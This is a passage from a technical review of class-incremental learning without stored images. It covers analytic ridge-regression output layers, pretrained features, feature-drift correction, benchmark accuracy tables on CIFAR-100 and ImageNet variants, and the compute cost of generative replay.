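The bound falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole sequence of tasks several times. With $c$ rounds, Chen and colleagues give a method that needs about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}\,db$ bits, ignoring smaller factors. For ten tasks and an error of 1%, the multiplier on $db$ drops from 1,000 with one round to 10 with six. Each round returns to the old tasks' data, unlike the many passes a network makes within one session. This is possible when old classes keep reappearing, but not when the old images are permanently unavailable.

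### Why much smaller stores can still work

A worst-case bound applies to problems constructed to be as hard as possible. Alice's secrets are independent random numbers, so knowing one doesn't help predict the next. In photographs, by contrast, foxes and badgers both have fur, so a feature learned for one helps with the other.

For a simple enough model, an exact summary can be far smaller than the data. Suppose a model multiplies fixed features by weights and uses the squared error as its loss. If $\theta^*$ are the best weights for all old data, the old loss at any other weights is exactly

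$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad H = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{old}} \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$$

This is the earlier formula for the damage from weight drift, but here it is exact. With 512 features, $H$ is a 512 × 512 matrix whether it summarises a thousand images or a million. The learner can add each new task's contribution to $H$ and delete the images without losing anything that joint training would need.

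*Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to logistic regression, which amounts to training an output layer on fixed features. Khan and Swaroop had shown in 2021 that an exact compact memory exists for this case too, and that its size depends on the number of independent directions in the features, not on the number of images. But calculating it requires all the old data, so Jung and colleagues approximate it with a small set of artificial feature vectors chosen to reproduce the curvature of the old loss.

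On ImageNet split into tasks, the method reaches 60% accuracy with a memory equal to 0.3% of the data, while replay of stored examples reaches 30% with the same memory. When the memory is 2% of the data, the method reaches 74%, compared with 77.6% for training on everything. A summary of the features can therefore hold much more useful information than original examples that take up the same space. But this result depends on the features staying fixed. If the network also trains its feature extractor, $\phi(x)$ changes with every session, and the stored summary gradually stops matching the features the network computes for the old images.

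## How much is recovered by storing none

With fixed features and a squared-error loss, the old images are provably unnecessary, because ridge regression can compute the output weights directly from an exact summary of the old data.

### An exact update for fixed features

Let $X$ hold the features of all training images so far, one row per image. Let $Y$ hold their labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression finds the output weights $W$ that minimise

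$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. The gradient is zero when $X^\top(XW-Y)+\lambda W=0$, which gives

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}H,\qquad G=\sum_x\phi(x)\,\phi(x)^\top,\qquad H=\sum_x\phi(x)\,y(x)^\top$$

The images affect $W$ only through the two sums, so the learner can delete each image after adding its contribution to both. $G$ is the matrix called $H$ in the earlier summary, while $H$ now holds the features times the labels. A new class gets its own column in $H$, which starts at zero because no earlier image belongs to that class. The sums don't depend on the order of the images, so training in ten tasks, a hundred tasks or a single joint session gives the same weights, with no recency bias.

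Suppose the learner has one fox photograph, with features $(2,1)$, and $\lambda=1$. The fox weights are then $(0.33, 0.17)$. An otter photograph with features $(1,2)$ would get a fox score of 0.67, not far below the fox photograph's own 0.83. Adding the otter photograph to the sums gives

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The fox weights become $(0.4,-0.1)$, and the otter photograph's fox score drops to 0.2. The second feature now has a negative weight for foxes, although the learner deleted the fox photograph before the otter photograph arrived. The learner can still compare classes from different tasks because all classes share the inverse of $G+\lambda I$, a coupling that *SPARCL* (2026) emphasises. Fine-tuning can't make this comparison.

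ViT-B/16 outputs 768 features, so $G$ contains 589,824 numbers. At four bytes each, they occupy 2.4 MB, as much as 768 CIFAR-100 images, no matter how many images the learner has seen. $H$ adds 0.3 MB for 100 classes. Each image passes through the feature extractor only once, and solving for $W$ takes about 150 million multiply-add operations, fewer than a ResNet-50 uses to process one photograph. The total computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of images rather than the square of the number of tasks.

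*ACIL* (2022) introduced this approach as analytic class-incremental learning. *DS-AL* (2024) uses an equivalent form that stores the inverse $R_t=(G_t+\lambda I)^{-1}$ and corrects the existing weights after each task:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+R_t X_t^\top\left(Y_t-X_tW_{t-1}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the error of the old weights on the new images. In these equivalence results, "joint" means fitting only the output layer on all the data, with the feature extractor still frozen.

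### What poor features cost

An exact output layer can't add information that the features lack. When Masana and colleagues froze the feature extractor after the first ten CIFAR-100 classes, accuracy after all ten tasks was 14.4%, compared with 66.3% for joint training.

The features were probably somewhat better than 14.4% suggests, because the output layer also had to learn without old images. FeTrIL, which also freezes the extractor after the first task, makes substitutes for the missing data by taking the features of a similar new class and shifting them so that their average matches the stored average of the old class. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.9% for FeTrIL with a ResNet-18. The network is different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but even 34.9% is poor, because a network doesn't learn enough from ten classes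 to distinguish a hundred.

### Pretrained features

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, applied ridge regression to the fixed features of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and, in one version, trained further on the 1,000-class ImageNet. To improve the features, they trained a small number of added weights on the first task before freezing the network. They also multiplied the 768 features by a fixed random matrix to produce 10,000 numbers, and applied a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each.

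The resulting numbers depend on combinations of features, so a linear output layer can separate classes that it couldn't separate before. Without the nonlinear function, the projection didn't help. The projection also enlarges $G$ to 100 million numbers, or 400 MB. With the random matrix and the sums for 200 classes, the total is 439 MB, which matches the larger of the two RanPAC versions in Li and colleagues' memory comparison.

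| CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, pretrained ViT-B/16 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 83.4% |
| Ridge regression | 87.0% |
| With random projection | 89.0% |
| With training on the first task | 90.6% |
| With both | 92.2% |
| Joint training of the output layer only | 87.9% |
| Joint fine-tuning of the whole network | 93.8% |

RanPAC stores no old images and finishes 1.6 points below joint fine-tuning. It beats joint training of the output layer because its random projection and first-task training give it better features.

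*AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) adapts the features after every task without changing the pretrained network. It gives each class a target position based on its average features and moves targets apart if they are too close. Ridge regression then finds a map that brings each class's images near its target. The learner stores the sum of each class's features separately from the target, so it can change the target after deleting the images.

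Because this map changes as classes arrive, the final output layer can't keep adding to its old sums. Instead, for each class, the learner draws 100 artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with the class's stored average and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. It passes these vectors through the current map and fits a new output layer to the results. The method causes very little forgetting. When told which task each image came from, the learner classified the first ten CIFAR-100 classes with 98.7% accuracy right after learning them and 98.6% after all ten tasks.

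The table gives final accuracy without old images, then the accuracy of joint fine-tuning with the same type of pretrained network. DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 were both pretrained without labels, and MoCo-v3 used the much smaller 1,000-class ImageNet.

| Dataset | RanPAC / joint, ImageNet-21K | AnaCP / joint, DINOv2 | AnaCP / joint, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.2% / 93.8% | 92.2% / 93.4% | 83.7% / 87.5% |
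| CUB (bird species) | 90.3% / 90.5% | 90.6% / 89.9% | 78.6% / 79.2% |
| TinyImageNet | – | 87.4% / 88.8% | 79.3% / 82.5% |
| Cars (car models) | 77.7% / 86.9% | 90.7% / 89.9% | 78.7% / 82.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 78.1% / 86.6% | 86.6% / 88.8% | 67.3% / 73.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 61.8% / 70.8% | – | – |

With the strongest network, storing no images lowers accuracy by at most about two points. With a weaker network, the drop is larger on every dataset, because joint fine-tuning can improve features that stay fixed in a frozen network.

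Accuracy averaged over all stages is higher than final accuracy. With DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, AnaCP averages 95.4% and RanPAC 94.1%, though RanPAC ends at 90.1%. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, SAFE has the highest average, 92.8%, of the exemplar-free methods compared in *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026). These averages can't be compared with joint-training accuracy at the last stage.

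The joint-training figures also vary between papers. Tan and colleagues report 88.0% for joint training of a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, which RanPAC exceeds by four points without training on all the data at once. They also report that their own method matches joint training on ImageNet-R, but this means little if the joint run was weak, and theirs reached only 75.2%, compared with 86.6% in McDonnell and colleagues' experiments.

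Pretraining doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trained a small adapter and classifier on top. They represented each old class by several clusters of features and sampled from these clusters during later tasks. The final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 37.1%, above the 9.1% of fine-tuning in the same set-up but less than half of AnaCP's accuracy with MoCo-v3.

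### Whether the network already knew the classes

ImageNet-21K probably covers most of the classes in CIFAR-100, so the high scores may reflect what the model learned in pretraining more than an ability to learn new classes in stages.

Momeni and colleagues use networks pretrained without labels to reduce this problem, but the pretraining images may still show the same kinds of objects. TinyImageNet consists of reduced ImageNet photographs, and MoCo-v3 was pretrained on ImageNet. Joint training of a linear output layer on MoCo-v3's frozen features reaches 81.1% on TinyImageNet, only 1.4 points below full fine-tuning. On car models it reaches 42.0%, 40 points below full fine-tuning. Car models also differ in finer details than most TinyImageNet classes, so the overlap may not fully explain the difference between the two results.

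Javadi and colleagues' classifier bases its decisions on concepts people can understand, such as visible body parts, and creates substitutes for old features by FeTrIL's shifting method. For their ImageNet tests, they used a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on scenes instead of objects, with photographs from Places365 labelled by type of place. Over ten equal tasks, the classifier averaged 32.1%. Keeping every old image to train the layers above the frozen extractor raised this only to 33.3%.

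Deleting the images therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, even when pretraining had used a different kind of class. But both results are far below the roughly 70% that an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches after training on ImageNet itself. The requirement to use readable concepts probably explains some of this gap, and the unsuitable features probably explain much of the rest.

Another test uses no large pretraining set. Javadi and colleagues compile results for transformers that are first trained on only 50 CIFAR-100 classes, then learn the other 50 in ten tasks of five classes each.

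| Method | Average with ImageNet-21K pretraining | Average after training on 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 84.6% | 36.5% |
| DualPrompt | 81.3% | 26.8% |
| APG | 89.3% | 66.6% |
| CI-CBM | 85.6% | 59.5% |

L2P and DualPrompt, which learn small prompts for a frozen transformer, lose about 50 points. The comparison exaggerates the effect of pretraining, because the results in the second column also come from a much smaller transformer and a different division into tasks. But these changes are roughly the same for all four methods, and the other two lose only 23 to 26 points, so the prompt methods seem to depend much more on pretraining.

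The gap to joint training also widens when familiar classes appear in unfamiliar kinds of images. *One Adapter for All* (2026) describes ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) as far removed from the original ImageNet. RanPAC falls 8.5 points short of joint fine-tuning on ImageNet-R and 9.0 points short on ImageNet-A. However, both datasets take their classes from ImageNet, so they test a change in appearance rather than new classes.

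The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating a 92% score on CIFAR-100 as evidence that a network can learn new visual knowledge without forgetting. It doesn't undermine the exact update, which works equally well with good and bad features. An owner can check in advance whether a pretrained network is suitable by comparing a linear output layer with full fine-tuning on the first task's images.

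### Following old classes as the features change

When the existing features aren't good enough, the learner has to train the feature extractor too. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) calls this a dilemma, because freezing the extractor limits what the learner can learn, while updating it invalidates the stored sums.

Stored class averages have the same problem. If later training moves foxes to a different part of the feature space, the old fox average no longer represents them. The learner can't measure this drift directly, but it can run the new otter photographs through the old and new extractors and measure how their features moved. An early method, SDC, shifts each old average by the average of these movements, weighted toward new images near the old class.

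Adding the average shift to an old class average isn't always enough to correct it. Suppose three otter photographs have values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for some feature, and later training doubles them to 1, 2 and 3. The average shift is 1, and adding it to a fox average of 2 gives 3. If the doubling applies to foxes too, the correct value is 4, which is what a line fitted to the three pairs of old and new otter values gives.

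Zhu and colleagues fit such a relationship for all 512 features of a ResNet-18 at once. With $z$ for the old features of a new image and $z'$ for its new ones, they solve

$$\min_{A,b}\;\sum\lVert z'-(Az+b)\rVert^2+\rho\,\lVert A-I\rVert^2$$

and move each old class's average and covariance matrix to

$$\hat\mu_c=A\mu_c+b,\qquad \hat\Sigma_c=A\Sigma_cA^\top$$

They then sample artificial features of the old classes from normal distributions with these values and train the output layer on them together with real features of the new classes. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, skipping the correction lowers final accuracy from 51.3% to 47.0%.

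The $\rho$ penalty keeps $A$ close to the identity matrix in directions where the new images provide little information. The method thus assumes that features haven't changed in those directions, which may be wrong for an old class that looks nothing like the new ones.

Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, argue that real drift is too irregular for simple corrections. They compared the first classes' features before and after later training, aligning the two sets as closely as possible with rigid transformations such as rotation. The distance that remained on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.35–0.40, well above the 0.1 they allow for nearly linear drift. But their test doesn't rule out the correction that Zhu and colleagues use, because a matrix $A$ can stretch some directions more than others, and the test would count such stretching as irregular.

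Yi and colleagues' correction keeps a representative image for each of several points in a class and measures how the image's features move. It improves final accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.1 points with one method for adapting a pretrained transformer and by 2.7 with another. These gains give some idea of how much the indirect estimates miss, but the correction requires storing old images. Without this correction, their best result with a transformer pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet is 92.6% average accuracy and 88.5% final accuracy.

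### Limiting the drift during training

Preventing harmful drift in the first place also helps. Shifting all the old logits by the same amount leaves the ranking of the old classes unchanged, so only the differences between the logits matter. With $K$ old classes, these differences depend on at most $K-1$ directions in the feature space, or 9 of 512 after the first ten classes. During later training, Zhu and colleagues penalise movement along these directions 50 times more strongly than movement along the others.

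Removing the strong penalty lowers final accuracy by 9.9 points, more than twice as much as skipping the drift correction does. Protecting the same number of random directions lowers it by 4.6 points, so the choice of directions matters, as the choice of weights did in the two-weight example.

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Geometry-Anchored Transport Framework for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, estimate the map from old to new features during training instead of afterwards. They give more weight to errors along directions in which the features vary little. An error of 0.1 is one standard deviation if the variance is 0.01, and a tenth of one if the variance is 1. A small network learns what the linear part of the map misses, and another has to reconstruct the old features from the new ones, which helps prevent information from being lost during training. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks,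 the constraints on training raise final accuracy from 46.8% to 50.3%, and the complete method reaches 52.0%.

### Small and large first tasks

The table shows final accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on tasks of equal size. The ImageNet subset has 100 classes. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* uses maps in both directions between old and new features and requires the maps to be consistent.

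| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | TinyImageNet, 10 tasks | ImageNet subset, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 31.9% | 17.6% | 27.1% | 33.4% |
| FeTrIL (frozen after task 1) | 34.9% | 23.3% | 31.0% | 36.2% |
| *Two-Way Is Better Than One* | 50.6% | 41.5% | 35.4% | 52.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 51.3% | 41.2% | 40.4% | 58.9% |
| Xu and Krawczyk | 52.0% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 53.2% |

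Continuing to train the features and correcting for drift is clearly better than freezing them after a small first task. The three newest methods differ on ten-task CIFAR-100 by about as much as results vary between runs, but Zhu and colleagues' method does much better than the other two on the two larger datasets.

Joint training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 65.9% in Verwimp and colleagues' experiments. A transformer of similar size, also trained from scratch, reached 76.1% in one part of *DRDN* and 81.5% in another. The two best results fall between 14 and 30 points short of these figures. The range is wide because the networks and training procedures differ, but even a 14-point gap is many times the gap for a good pretrained network. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, split into ten tasks, Zhu and colleagues' method ends at 42.3%, nearly 30 points below ordinary training.

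Covariance matrices take up a lot of space here too. With 512 features and 100 classes, they need about 52 MB even in compact form, a third the size of the whole CIFAR-100 training set. Xu and Krawczyk first reduce the features to 64, which brings the total below 1 MB.

A large first task makes the problem much easier because the network learns more of its features before it has anything to forget. FeTrIL averages 51.2% over ten equal tasks, but 65.2% when it starts with 50 classes and adds five at a time. The average for EFC, which protects the feature directions that matter most to old classes, rises from 58.1% to 68.2%. Part of the increase comes from the metric, which gives higher scores to networks that change little after a large first task.

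In the same large-first-task setting, the concept-based classifier of Javadi and colleagues averages 60.5% without old images and 63.5% with all of them. The gap is three points, but both versions use features frozen after the first 50 classes. Joint training of the whole network could improve those features, so it would probably widen the gap.

### Generating the missing images

In van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, replaying generated images worked for handwritten digits but failed on CIFAR-100, where replaying generated features did better. The generator also has to learn in stages, and Javadi and colleagues point out that it can forget old classes just as a classifier does.

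Generating images can also take a lot of compute. Suppose a generator takes 50 steps per image, and each step uses as much compute as classifying one image. Training on an image once uses about three times as much compute as classifying it, so generating an image uses about as much as training on it 17 times. If the learner makes 170 training passes per task and reuses the same generated images in each, generating them adds about a tenth to the compute needed to train on them. If it generates new images for every pass, the total is about 18 times the compute of training alone. Training the generator takes additional compute.

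Sampling features takes much less computation. On TinyImageNet, Zhu and colleagues needed 2.5 seconds per task to train the output layer on real and sampled features, and 3.8 seconds to correct the drift, out of a total of 718 seconds. An image generator could still be useful if the feature extractor needs retraining, because sampled features can train only the layers above it. A large pretrained generator would not have to learn foxes in stages, but only if its training images had included them.
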